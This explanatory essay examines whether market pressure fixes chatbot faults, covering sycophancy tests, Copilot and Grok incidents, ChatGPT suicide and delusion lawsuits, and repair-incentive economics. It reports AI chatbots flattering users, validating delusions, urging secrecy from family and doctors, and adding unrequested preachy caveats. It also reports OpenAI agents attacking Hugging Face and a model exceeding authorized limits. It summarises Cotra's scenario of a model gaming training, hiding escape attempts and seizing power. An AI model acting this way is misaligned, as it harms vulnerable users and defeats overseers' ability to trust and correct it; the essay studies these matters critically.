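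The tests also measure different things. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's false claim even though it can otherwise answer correctly, from sycophantic praise, such as telling the user they are fantastic. Its analysis of models' internal workings indicates that these are distinct behaviors, so a company could train away much of the praise and leave the agreement nearly untouched. Cheng and colleagues measured a third behavior, endorsing bad conduct, which a chatbot can do without stating anything false or paying a compliment. A chatbot could do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and OpenAI's single score doesn't show which kinds of sycophancy fell.

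Test results can also depend on whether researchers use a chatbot's app or its API. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gave the same prompts to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash through their consumer apps and their APIs. Some prompts were Reddit posts by people the forum had judged to be at fault. The researchers scored whether the replies validated the writer, were indirect or accepted the writer's framing. As the title indicates, the results differed between app and API. Bowman and colleagues likewise warned that their API tests might not match ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and filters. Many academic benchmarks use the API, so they may not quite measure the chatbot most people use.

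### Cold, preachy or stubborn

A company can lower a sycophancy score by making its chatbot less likely to change its answer, even when the user is right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested for this by including questions that a model had first answered wrong and having the user or another source assert the correct answer. Models that accepted fewer false claims also tended to accept fewer true ones, with a correlation of 0.90 among models with published weights. The pattern included models given simple treatments for sycophancy, such as a system prompt against it or a direct adjustment to the model's internal state.

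*Room to Reconsider* (2026) suggests that this trade-off depends partly on how long the model can reason. When the researchers cut replies short, suppressing sycophancy also suppressed self-correction. When a model could finish its reasoning, the two no longer moved together, and self-correction became the larger effect. If this holds for commercial products, quick default chatbots may be more at risk of stubbornness than versions that reason at length. The two papers used different tests, so it is too early to call the trade-off unavoidable or solved.

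Whether giving way to an objection does harm overall depends on how often the model was right in the first place. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the user objects every time. If it abandons a tenth of its correct answers and repairs half of its wrong ones, it loses 8 and gains 10. A better model that starts with 90 correct answers and reacts the same way loses 9 and gains only 5. A benchmark that counts only the abandoned answers would miss that the first model came out ahead. (Real users presumably object more often when the answer is wrong, which makes listening to them more worthwhile.)

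Complaints about tone are harder to test. AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Users Say the Model Has Become Cold and Preachy* describes people who shared something pleasant and got a reality check they hadn't asked for. In one case, a user mentioned that their crush had complimented their looks, and ChatGPT said it understood why that "would feel exciting" before adding a caution. AI Productivity is a small outlet relaying complaints, so its article is weak evidence of how common such replies were.

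OpenAI's announcements make the complaint more credible. The company said in March 2026 that GPT-5.3 Instant had fewer unnecessary dead ends and caveats, and in September that GPT-6 Astra was less likely to add "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats". It is unlikely to have advertised these changes if it thought the earlier models had the balance right. Neither statement shows that the work against sycophancy caused the problem, since caveats can also come from safety training on dangerous subjects. The *FIGS* results are closer to direct evidence, because an instruction to put accuracy first made models withhold validation that people deserved.

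### Faults that came back

Sydney's hostility seemed to return a year after Microsoft first limited the chats. In late February 2024, people posted threatening or callous replies from Copilot, the renamed Bing chatbot. In some, it demanded worship under the name SupremacyAGI, and in another it told a user who had mentioned having PTSD that it did not care whether they lived or died. Microsoft attributed the replies to prompts people had deliberately written to bypass its safety systems, and said it had strengthened its filters.

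That explanation fits the worship demands well, because users were passing around a prompt that set up the character. But a user can also end up in a distressing conversation without trying to make the chatbot misbehave. Microsoft had changed the model and the product several times since 2023, so the Copilot replies may have had a different cause from Sydney's. The replies still show that, after a year of work, the chatbot was not reliably civil when provoked.

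One repair to Grok failed because the chatbot could read about the scandal online. Days after xAI apologized for the "MechaHitler" posts, it acknowledged a problem with how Grok 4 answered questions about its surname. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced in Willison (2025), Grok has no surname, so when someone asked for it, the model searched the internet and found the viral MechaHitler meme. When asked for its opinion, the model sometimes looked up what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company.

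xAI edited the prompt to tell Grok that it should reason independently, and that it could not trust outside sources about its own identity. Later it added the words "even when asked" to the second instruction, presumably because the first wording had not been enough. The further checks on prompt edits that xAI promised in May had not prevented the "MechaHitler" update either, which came 54 days after the "white genocide" replies.

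Complaints about ChatGPT's flattery had also returned by the spring of 2026. AI Productivity's *ChatGPT's Sycophancy Problem Persists Nearly a Year After OpenAI Promised Fixes* (2026) reports that a post mocking the chatbot's habit of replying "You're absolutely right!" reached the front page of the ChatGPT forum on March 7. The post's popularity shows that plenty of users still recognized the habit seven months after GPT-5's release, but not how often the chatbot behaved this way or whether it was worse than a few months earlier.

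### Which of OpenAI's promises can anyone check?

OpenAI has kept its promise to test for sycophancy with at least one model, GPT-5, for which it published the results. It may still run the test on every release, but outsiders can't confirm that from the system cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI also went somewhat further by adding emotional reliance to its safety testing. In May 2025, it admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process, but by November it was reporting the topic among its standard safety tests for new models.

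The promise to let bad behavior block a launch is much harder to verify, because the public would normally not find out if OpenAI held back a flattering model after a review. In the published cases, OpenAI went ahead with the launch, releasing GPT-5.1 Instant despite the possible setback on emotional reliance and GPT-5.3 Instant despite the decline on self-harm. These releases did not break the promise, which was to formally consider such problems as reasons to block a launch. OpenAI had also looked at live results before releasing both models and found them less worrying than the fixed tests. But the releases show that a measured decline is not enough on its own to stop a launch.

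For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it. The company adopted them as part of its protections against harmful cyber actions, not because of how the model talks to people.

There is little public evidence that OpenAI has run the opt-in "alpha" phase, which it had promised only "in some cases". The system cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant mention experiments on live traffic but no volunteer testers. This is only weak evidence that no alpha phase took place, since a company might not describe a trial of a chatbot's personality in a safety report.

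The release notes became more detailed in the first weeks after the promise and less consistent later. OpenAI has been more forthcoming in its system cards, where it admits declines from one model to the next. It has also corrected the Astra card since publication, revising some health scores after finding a misconfigured test and adding limitations to the section on alignment. But few ChatGPT users will open a system card, and the promise was about the release notes that announce each update.

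## Which harms do users and the press notice late or not at all?

Harms go unnoticed longest when they develop in private, over weeks, in conversations that the user values. Users noticed the clumsy flattery of ChatGPT's April 2025 update within a day. Some people became delusional or suicidal while talking to ChatGPT that year, but the public learned about most of them months later, from lawsuits and newspaper investigations.

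Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, about two weeks before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew. That update therefore played no part in his death, and the rollback restored the late-March version, which he had probably been using. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, 137 days after he died.

### Why the people affected rarely complain

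Thousands of people read Grok's worst posts, but normally only the user reads a ChatGPT conversation, so nobody else can object to it unless the user shares it or a relative finds it later. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line to Adam but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended.

The parents of Bowen Wan make a similar claim. Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after coming off her medication over about 25 days. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the suit alleges that GPT-4o planned the reduction, told her not to mention it to her doctor and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed it. The allegations are unproven, but if they are true, the chatbot helped keep the problem from the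 people best placed to notice it.

Slow change is also hard to see from any single exchange. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that, according to his family, he had occasionally asked ChatGPT about homework, cameras and hiking routes for nearly three years. In January 2026 he started reading Marcus Aurelius and asked whether Stoicism was a cult. The family alleges that over the next three months the chatbot steered him toward nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death.

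Mathias's father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three ChatGPT sessions. A parent who glanced at one of those sessions might well have seen a clever boy reading philosophy. According to the family, 23 days before he died Mathias asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and it alerted nobody.

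Users may also like the behavior that harms them. ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. As long as he believed this, he had no reason to complain. He would more likely have clicked thumbs-up, come back the next day, and appeared in OpenAI's metrics as a satisfied customer. Once such a belief collapses, users may be too ashamed to complain.

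### What OpenAI knew in 2025

OpenAI knew about the general danger long before it knew how many people were in trouble. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger tested the company's language model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI's study with MIT, begun in late 2024, linked heavy use of ChatGPT to worse mental and social outcomes.

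In March 2025, OpenAI's executives received grateful emails from some people who used its chatbot. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it could not tell whether these people were a few eccentrics or part of a much larger group.

By June, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was telling colleagues about his team's work on vulnerable users. Some responded by describing the difficult experiences of their own relatives and friends. OpenAI was therefore working on the problem before the Raine lawsuit, although the public knew little about it.

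In November, the New York Times reported that it had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died, including Adam. The true number of such crises is almost certainly higher, because reporters could find only people who had told someone or whose families had read their chats. It is less clear how many of these people ChatGPT harmed, since some may already have been ill and might have had a crisis anyway.

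### From 0.07 percent to 560,000 people

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives OpenAI's own estimates of the share of users whose conversations showed each sign in a given week. The last column multiplies that share by the 800 million people who were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
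| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* puts the number affected at about three million a week, roughly the sum of the three rows. But OpenAI noted that the groups overlap, so the total could be from 1.2 million to just under three million. The audience has since grown to 900 million weekly users, as OpenAI reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the same rate, 630,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

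These figures estimate how many people showed signs of trouble, and even those estimates are uncertain. OpenAI explained that a system for detecting rare events must accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 people in every million show signs of psychosis or mania. If the system finds 400 of them and wrongly flags 300 others, it will report 700 people, or 0.07 percent, when the true rate is 0.05 percent. Across 800 million users, the difference would be 160,000 people. The estimate could also be too low, if the system misses more people than it wrongly flags.

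Even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT caused the symptoms. The World Health Organization estimates that about 0.3 percent of people worldwide have schizophrenia, more than four times the share of users OpenAI flagged. ChatGPT has so many users that a large number would have psychosis even if it had never made anyone ill, although many people with schizophrenia are stable in any given week and others would not reveal their symptoms to a chatbot. The same caution applies to the figure for attachment.

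To measure the chatbot's effect, OpenAI would need a comparison, such as whether signs of mania became more common among people who received the flattering version in its April A/B test than among those who kept the old one. Even a large test might include too few cases to settle the question, but it would be much better evidence than a single week's total.

A serious change in a rare problem is also easy to miss. If the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania rose from 0.06 to 0.07 percent, there would be 80,000 more of them a week. But someone who read the chats of 10,000 random users would expect to find seven such people instead of six, and would have no reason to think anything had changed. User complaints wouldn't reveal the increase either, because nobody can tell from their own conversations that a rare problem has become slightly more common.

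Several mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 percent of people are prone to delusional thinking. That estimate is compatible with OpenAI's 0.07 percent, since far more people are susceptible to a condition than show signs of it in a particular week. But it suggests that a more flattering chatbot could affect many more people than OpenAI counted.

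### What prompted the later safeguards?

OpenAI's own research seems to have led to the deepest changes, and the Raine lawsuit is the clearest cause of the fastest ones. These causes are hard to separate completely because the research was partly a response to the April backlash and to messages from troubled users.

The best evidence that the work began before the lawsuit is OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which says the company was already developing better tests for emotional distress when it released GPT-5 on August 7. OpenAI deployed the resulting update on October 3. By then it faced the lawsuit, and the US Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. The lawsuit and the order may have sped up the update, but they cannot have started the work.

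Users would probably never have asked for the October update, because their main complaint about GPT-5's manner was that it was too cold. On OpenAI's new test, the August version behaved as the company wanted in only 27 percent of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, compared with 92 percent for the October version. The first figure is low partly because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. Clinicians who compared answers found a smaller improvement, with the October version giving 39 percent fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so even specialists would sometimes have disagreed about whether there was a fault to report.

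The lawsuit most clearly influenced the parental controls, which OpenAI promised within days of the suit and introduced in September, about a month after it. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. This addresses the secrecy of the conversation, but only for parents who think to set it up. Parents who see their teenager using ChatGPT for homework may not think they need it.

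In May 2026, OpenAI announced a safeguard against gradual harm. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes, called safety summaries, that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. Someone might express a harmful intention in one chat, then ask a question in the next that would look harmless on its own. OpenAI said that these and related changes improved safe responses across separate conversations by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 percent in cases of harm to others. It did not give the starting rates, so the 39 percent improvement could mean a rise from 20 to about 28 percent or from 70 to about 97 percent.

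The announcement does not mention a particular incident. But it came three months after a ChatGPT user committed a mass shooting in Canada, and by then OpenAI faced many lawsuits over suicides and delusions. At least one of these probably influenced the company's priorities.

Most of these changes still count as commercial corrections under the test used earlier, because no law specifically required them. But few followed the usual sequence of a bad answer, a wave of complaints and a fix. The families who sued were relatives of users and often weren't OpenAI customers themselves. The press mattered mainly because reporters spent months looking for people in crisis.

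### Character.AI and its youngest users

Character.AI eventually took more drastic action than OpenAI. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy sued the company. Her son had died that February after becoming attached to one of its characters. Character.AI added safety features over the following year, then announced on October 29, 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. It first limited their chats to two hours a day and completed the ban by November 25, about 21 months after the boy's death.

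Character.AI said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators. Its young users had not asked for the change, and some were distraught about losing their companions. The company probably gave up less business than it might seem, because fewer than 10 percent of its users reported being under 18. Some of the rest had presumably lied about their age, and the company planned to use age checks to identify them.

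Unlike OpenAI's safeguards, a ban can protect a teenager even if no one notices that the teenager is in trouble. OpenAI's alerts work only if the system detects distress, and its safety summaries work only if it detects a pattern. But a ban depends on identifying minors correctly, does nothing for vulnerable adults, and takes the chatbot away from many young people it was not harming. That loss would be much greater with ChatGPT, which teenagers use for schoolwork.

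OpenAI chose to keep teenagers as users and in August 2026 introduced a version of ChatGPT for them, with stronger protections around topics such as suicide and sexual chats. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that two months later the watchdog group Common Sense Media said some of these protections did not work as intended. The group urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until the company could offer teenagers a safe product. Common Sense Media makes a point of testing such products, and a parent would have had a harder time finding the same gaps.

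### The lawsuits and laws by late 2026

The Raine case was the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI over a user's suicide, and many more followed. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT had caused psychological harm, for instance by reinforcing delusions or endorsing suicidal thoughts. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that one question the cases share is whether GPT-4o was a defective product.

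Some suits concern people who may never have used ChatGPT. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). Like the women in Grok's pictures, Adams could not have protected herself by canceling a subscription. A federal judge let a related suit continue in April 2026, but the ruling was about overlapping court cases and did not establish that the chatbot was to blame (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths*, 2026).

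Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe. The states also cite its sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement. They want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works, especially for young users, along with penalties and damages (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026).

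By early December, the central question of causation was still open. OpenAI has argued in the Raine case that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The company also says initial filings leave out much of the context. That is a fair warning, since plaintiffs choose which messages to quote, though OpenAI has an interest in making it.

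OpenAI also invokes free speech. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge in the earlier case against Character.AI rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output and let most of the claims proceed. In January 2026, Character.AI agreed to settle, so no jury in that case decided whether the chatbot was responsible.

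The free-speech group FIRE objects more broadly to such suits in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*. It cites a case in which two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide, and the court refused to hold the publisher liable because of the effect liability would have on free expression. FIRE expects developers who face broad liability to withhold useful advice from everyone. That would be a real loss, and users would notice it much sooner than a rise in delusions. But the comparison fits a single wrong answer better than it fits the Habib family's allegations, because a mushroom guide doesn't adapt to one reader's state of mind over three months.

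Legislators have started to require some of the monitoring that companies neglected. New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. California's law, as passed, also requires operators to report annually from July 2027 how many times they referred users to crisis services. This would give the public a regular figure that does not depend on a lawsuit or a leak, but it will be hard to interpret because it could rise either when more users are in distress or when a company gets better at detecting distress.

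### When the company notices and nobody else does

The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, was different because OpenAI had noticed the user beforehand. It closed Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 over violent content but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then died by suicide. OpenAI later acknowledged that the shooter had opened a second account, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

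OpenAI says that the messages did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk. The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) also reports an allegation, which OpenAI disputes, that officials responsible for public relations overruled the safety team. Nobody outside the company could have objected in June 2025, because the decision about whether to contact the authorities was not known outside it.

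Even if users had known, they might not have pressed OpenAI to alert the police. Many people tell ChatGPT things they would not tell anyone else, and some would object to a company that passed such conversations on. A low threshold for reporting would also expose many harmless people to investigation. OpenAI's lawyers point out that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, as Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports. The plaintiffs' case depends on how clear the warning signs in the conversations were.

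OpenAI asked the court to keep the material sealed, and the provincial government objected that this would hide more than 4,000 pages. On December 3, 2026, the judge ordered most of it into the public record, except for passages such as practical instructions for making weapons. Getting that order took a lawsuit by a government and almost 18 months from the closure of the account. A hearing on whether the 41 cases should move to Canada was scheduled for December 17.

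### Misbehavior outside the chat window

Chatbot users are even less likely to notice what a company's AI agents do elsewhere. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report.

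In this case the victim was a technology company that could detect an intrusion and had a strong incentive to publicize it. A person whose delusions ChatGPT has encouraged lacks that ability and that incentive. This may be why the public learned of the attack within days and of Adam Raine's death after more than four months.

OpenAI caught another problem before the public encountered it. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits. Users might still have influenced the decision indirectly, because OpenAI was already under intense scrutiny over the July attack. Outsiders cannot tell whether the same test results would have stopped the release a year earlier.

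## Can commercial pressure be relied on to correct chatbots?

Commercial pressure usually corrects a fault that people can see, dislike and blame on the company. It is much less reliable when users enjoy the fault, can't detect it or aren't the people it harms. Researchers and companies disagree about how many important faults commercial pressure will correct. The disagreement extends beyond chatbots to *alignment*, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. If companies must do that work to sell their products, outsiders have less reason to fund it or require it.

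### Learning from use

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from early 2025, presents the fullest case that releasing AI systems makes them safer. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at all mental tasks) to arrive as a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones. On that assumption, it made sense to hold systems back, as the company initially did with its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of systems, each more useful than the last, so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI calls this *iterative deployment* and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

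The flattering GPT-4o update, which came out within two months of that statement, fits this account fairly well. OpenAI's tests missed the fault, users found it over a weekend, and the company then built a test for it. OpenAI later said that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone, and that its tests would sometimes lag behind what it learned in practice.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a newer case, in which a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. This is good evidence that a company learns about a system by using it, but it doesn't show that the company has to sell the system first.

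The mistakes a company learns from can also harm other people. OpenAI published that account on July 20, 2026, the day it found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face during a test.

Use helps a company discover its chatbot's faults, and buyers are supposed to give it a reason to fix them. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that putting safety first reassured corporate buyers that its models were less risky than competitors'. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn) also credits this emphasis with helping the company win over big business. Amodei is describing his own sales pitch, but it is believable. A bank will want a polite chatbot because customers will blame the bank if the chatbot insults them. However, the bank has much less reason to ask whether the consumer version makes lonely people dependent on it.

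In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent, partly because developers can inspect and alter everything inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes their argument that developers can run many experiments to find the most effective change, and can reset the model's memory each time so that it can't adapt. Belrose and Pope were writing about controlling powerful AI rather than correcting chatbot misbehavior, but if they are right, chatbots should be fairly cheap to fix, and even mild public pressure should be enough to make developers do it.

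But their argument covers only the chatbot's side of a harmful conversation. A company can reset the model and rerun three months of messages to see what the chatbot would write, but it can't reset the person who wrote them. These experiments therefore can't show whether the chatbot would slowly change someone's beliefs or habits.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects more simply that even if AI control had an easy technical solution, people might not use it. Some will be too intent on competing to bother, and others won't believe in the danger. He is writing about people who build AI that pursues a goal at all costs, but a company can just as easily neglect a remedy for flattery.

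Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticized the company's statement of principles, arguing that it favors releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts, which fits that criticism.

OpenAI's stated position is more cautious than that decision. The company warns against assuming "alignment by default" and says it may limit some future systems to trusted users or test them in secure settings. Those precautions would help most if OpenAI took them before it had proof of harm.

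### Training a model to look good

Ajeya Cotra, another AI safety researcher, accepts part of the optimistic case but reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra (2022) imagines a company called Magma that trains a very capable model, Alex, largely on people's ratings of its work. Magma's researchers take ordinary precautions. When they notice bad behavior, they penalize it, train Alex on similar situations, and check on new examples that the behavior has stopped.

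Cotra expects commercial pressure to fix the faults that would make a product hard to sell. Her examples include prejudiced speech, deleting an entire codebase, and promoting self-harm or addictive behavior in users.

Cotra worries that training would also reward mistakes, because raters can only reward what looks good to them and are sometimes wrong. If Alex, her hypothetical AI model, has better information than a rater, it will sometimes score higher by repeating the rater's error than by correcting it. Cotra calls doing whatever earns the rating "playing the training game". Alex can score equally well by being honest if raters never make a mistake it could exploit, but it can't score higher that way.

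Penalties might then make the problem harder to see. If Magma catches Alex trying to escape human control and punishes the attempt, the training discourages attempts that people catch, but not necessarily others. Cotra expects the result to be a more patient model that gives fewer warning signs. In her scenario, copies of Alex eventually seize power.

If Cotra is right, a clean record is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks a model is equally likely to be honest or to be playing the training game, and that either kind would pass a set of tests 95 percent of the time. After the model passes, the odds are still even. The observer would learn more from a test that the model could not recognize as one, because a dishonest model would be more likely to fail it. She thinks optimists and pessimists could cite the same good behavior for years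 without settling their disagreement.

The chatbot scandals can be explained without scheming, since GPT-4o's flattery was conspicuous and xAI blamed Grok's Nazi posts on instructions in its prompt. But a milder version of Cotra's argument doesn't depend on scheming. If a company penalizes only the flattery its raters recognize, the flattery they miss will remain. The models in Williams and Carroll's simulations went somewhat further, manipulating the few susceptible users while behaving properly with everyone else.

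Cotra may also have been too optimistic about the faults that damage sales. She expected ordinary methods to fix the great majority of everyday safety problems, at least in a model as capable as Alex. Companies have had an obvious reason to remove flattery since April 2025, yet tests of models from 2026 still find plenty of it.

Belrose and Pope would reply that training makes a hidden plan unlikely. They argue that *gradient descent*, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training, would dismantle the parts of the network that served such a plan and use them to improve performance. Byrnes answers that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it, but he is writing about future AI that learns more like brains do. For models built like today's, he finds both the optimistic and the pessimistic arguments plausible.

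The argument that training would remove a chatbot's secret murder plot depends on the plot being useless for earning reward. It is less convincing for flattery, which can earn a higher score when raters fail to recognize it. Training would therefore not tend to remove such flattery.

In the *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra writes that an AI takeover is not inevitable. If it doesn't happen, she thinks it will be because people became worried enough about this kind of training to switch to another strategy. That worry could affect what companies do, but it goes well beyond the usual desire for a presentable product.

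### When the fault brings people back

A third view is that the market rewards some faults. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to engage people and keep them coming back was risky. If a fault keeps people engaged and coming back, a company that removes it may lose users to a rival that doesn't.

This can happen even if nobody wants the fault. After ChatGPT's success, OpenAI rapidly hired thousands of people, many from technology giants that aim to keep users on their screens. Return visits later counted in favor of the flattering GPT-4o update. If flattery improves the figures and a team keeps choosing the version with the best figures, its chatbot will gradually become more flattering.

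OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement", and a company benefits only up to a point from keeping people in conversation. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly price costs OpenAI more in computing power the more they talk to ChatGPT. The company's goal in October 2025 was for more people to use ChatGPT each day, which it could achieve without anybody staying for hours. The experiments also suggest that people don't reward more flattery than current chatbots already provide.

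But people in the same research gave lower ratings to a more candid chatbot, so a company could be worse off if it cut flattery much below its current level. An app that depends on advertising would also earn more from long conversations than one that charges a flat price. Companies therefore have a limited incentive to keep a popular fault, but it is probably strong enough to delay a repair.

### What can a user judge?

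These views can be right about different faults. Economists have long distinguished between qualities that buyers can judge and qualities they can't, and this distinction helps explain which faults the market is likely to correct.

In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that people can check before buying, such as the style of a dress, from qualities they discover only by using the product, such as the taste of canned tuna. Economists call products like tuna *experience goods*. Sellers have a reason to make them well because disappointed customers won't buy them again.

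In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni described a harder case, in which some qualities are expensive or impossible for buyers to judge even after the purchase. Their example was an appendix operation, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the appendix was diseased. Products with such qualities are called *credence goods* because buyers have to take the seller's word for those qualities.

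A chatbot is partly an experience good and partly a credence good. Users can easily judge its speed and manner, and programmers can run the code it writes. But users can rarely tell whether it would have given them the same opinion if they had leaned the other way. To find out, they would have to ask the question twice, expressing opposite leanings, and few people do that when they want advice.

Even factual error rates are hard to compare if users rarely check answers. Suppose one chatbot gets 5 percent of its answers wrong, another gets 10 percent wrong, and a user checks one answer in ten. Over 200 answers from each, the user would catch, on average, one error from the better chatbot and two from the worse one. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the user would have no good reason to switch.

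Publicity can help people judge a credence quality, which is one they can't assess even after using a product, as the screenshots of ChatGPT's flattery did. Published comparisons can do the same for errors or one-sided advice. Dependence is much harder to expose this way because nobody can see how the user's life would have gone without the chatbot.

Second opinions, medical licensing and malpractice suits protect patients who can't judge an operation. Chatbot users have fewer such protections, although the recent lawsuits against OpenAI may provide some.

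People outside the conversation have even less influence, because they buy nothing. Suppose a feature brings a company a profit of 10 but does 50 worth of harm to strangers. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would drop the feature. But if lawsuits, regulators and sympathetic customers make it pay for only a tenth, it pays 5 and still makes 5. Economists would call this harm underpriced. Grok's share of the US app market, for example, rose during the scandal over its sexualized pictures.

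### When does a repair pay?

A simple rule connects these arguments. Let *p* be the chance that the public finds out about a fault, *L* the company's loss if that happens, *C* the cost of the repair, and *G* the value of the engagement the company would give up by making it. A company that cares only about money repairs the fault when

*p* × *L* > *C* + *G*

The table applies the rule to three faults with invented numbers, setting *L* at 100 each time.

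| Fault | *p* | Expected loss (*p* × *L*) | *C* | *G* | Cost of repair (*C* + *G*) | Repaired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile persona | 0.9 | 90 | 5 | 5 | 10 | yes |
| Flattery before exposure | 0.3 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 40 | no |
| Flattery after exposure | 0.9 | 90 | 10 | 30 | 40 | yes |
| Private dependence | 0.05 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 40 | no |

In this example, the company tolerates flattery until the chance of exposure passes 0.4, then fixes the chatbot even though its behavior has not become any worse. This resembles what OpenAI did in April 2025, but the comparison is imperfect because the public reaction also gave OpenAI new information.

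The example also shows why cheap repairs might not be enough. Even if engineers could remove the flattery at no cost, the company would give up 30 in engagement to avoid an expected loss of 30. It would break even and have no financial reason to act. Belrose and Pope could therefore be right about the technology, and companies might still leave a popular fault in place.

If the chance of exposure stayed at 0.05, the loss from exposure would have to exceed 800 for a repair of private dependence to pay for itself. Lawsuits can help by making exposure more likely and adding damages to the loss.

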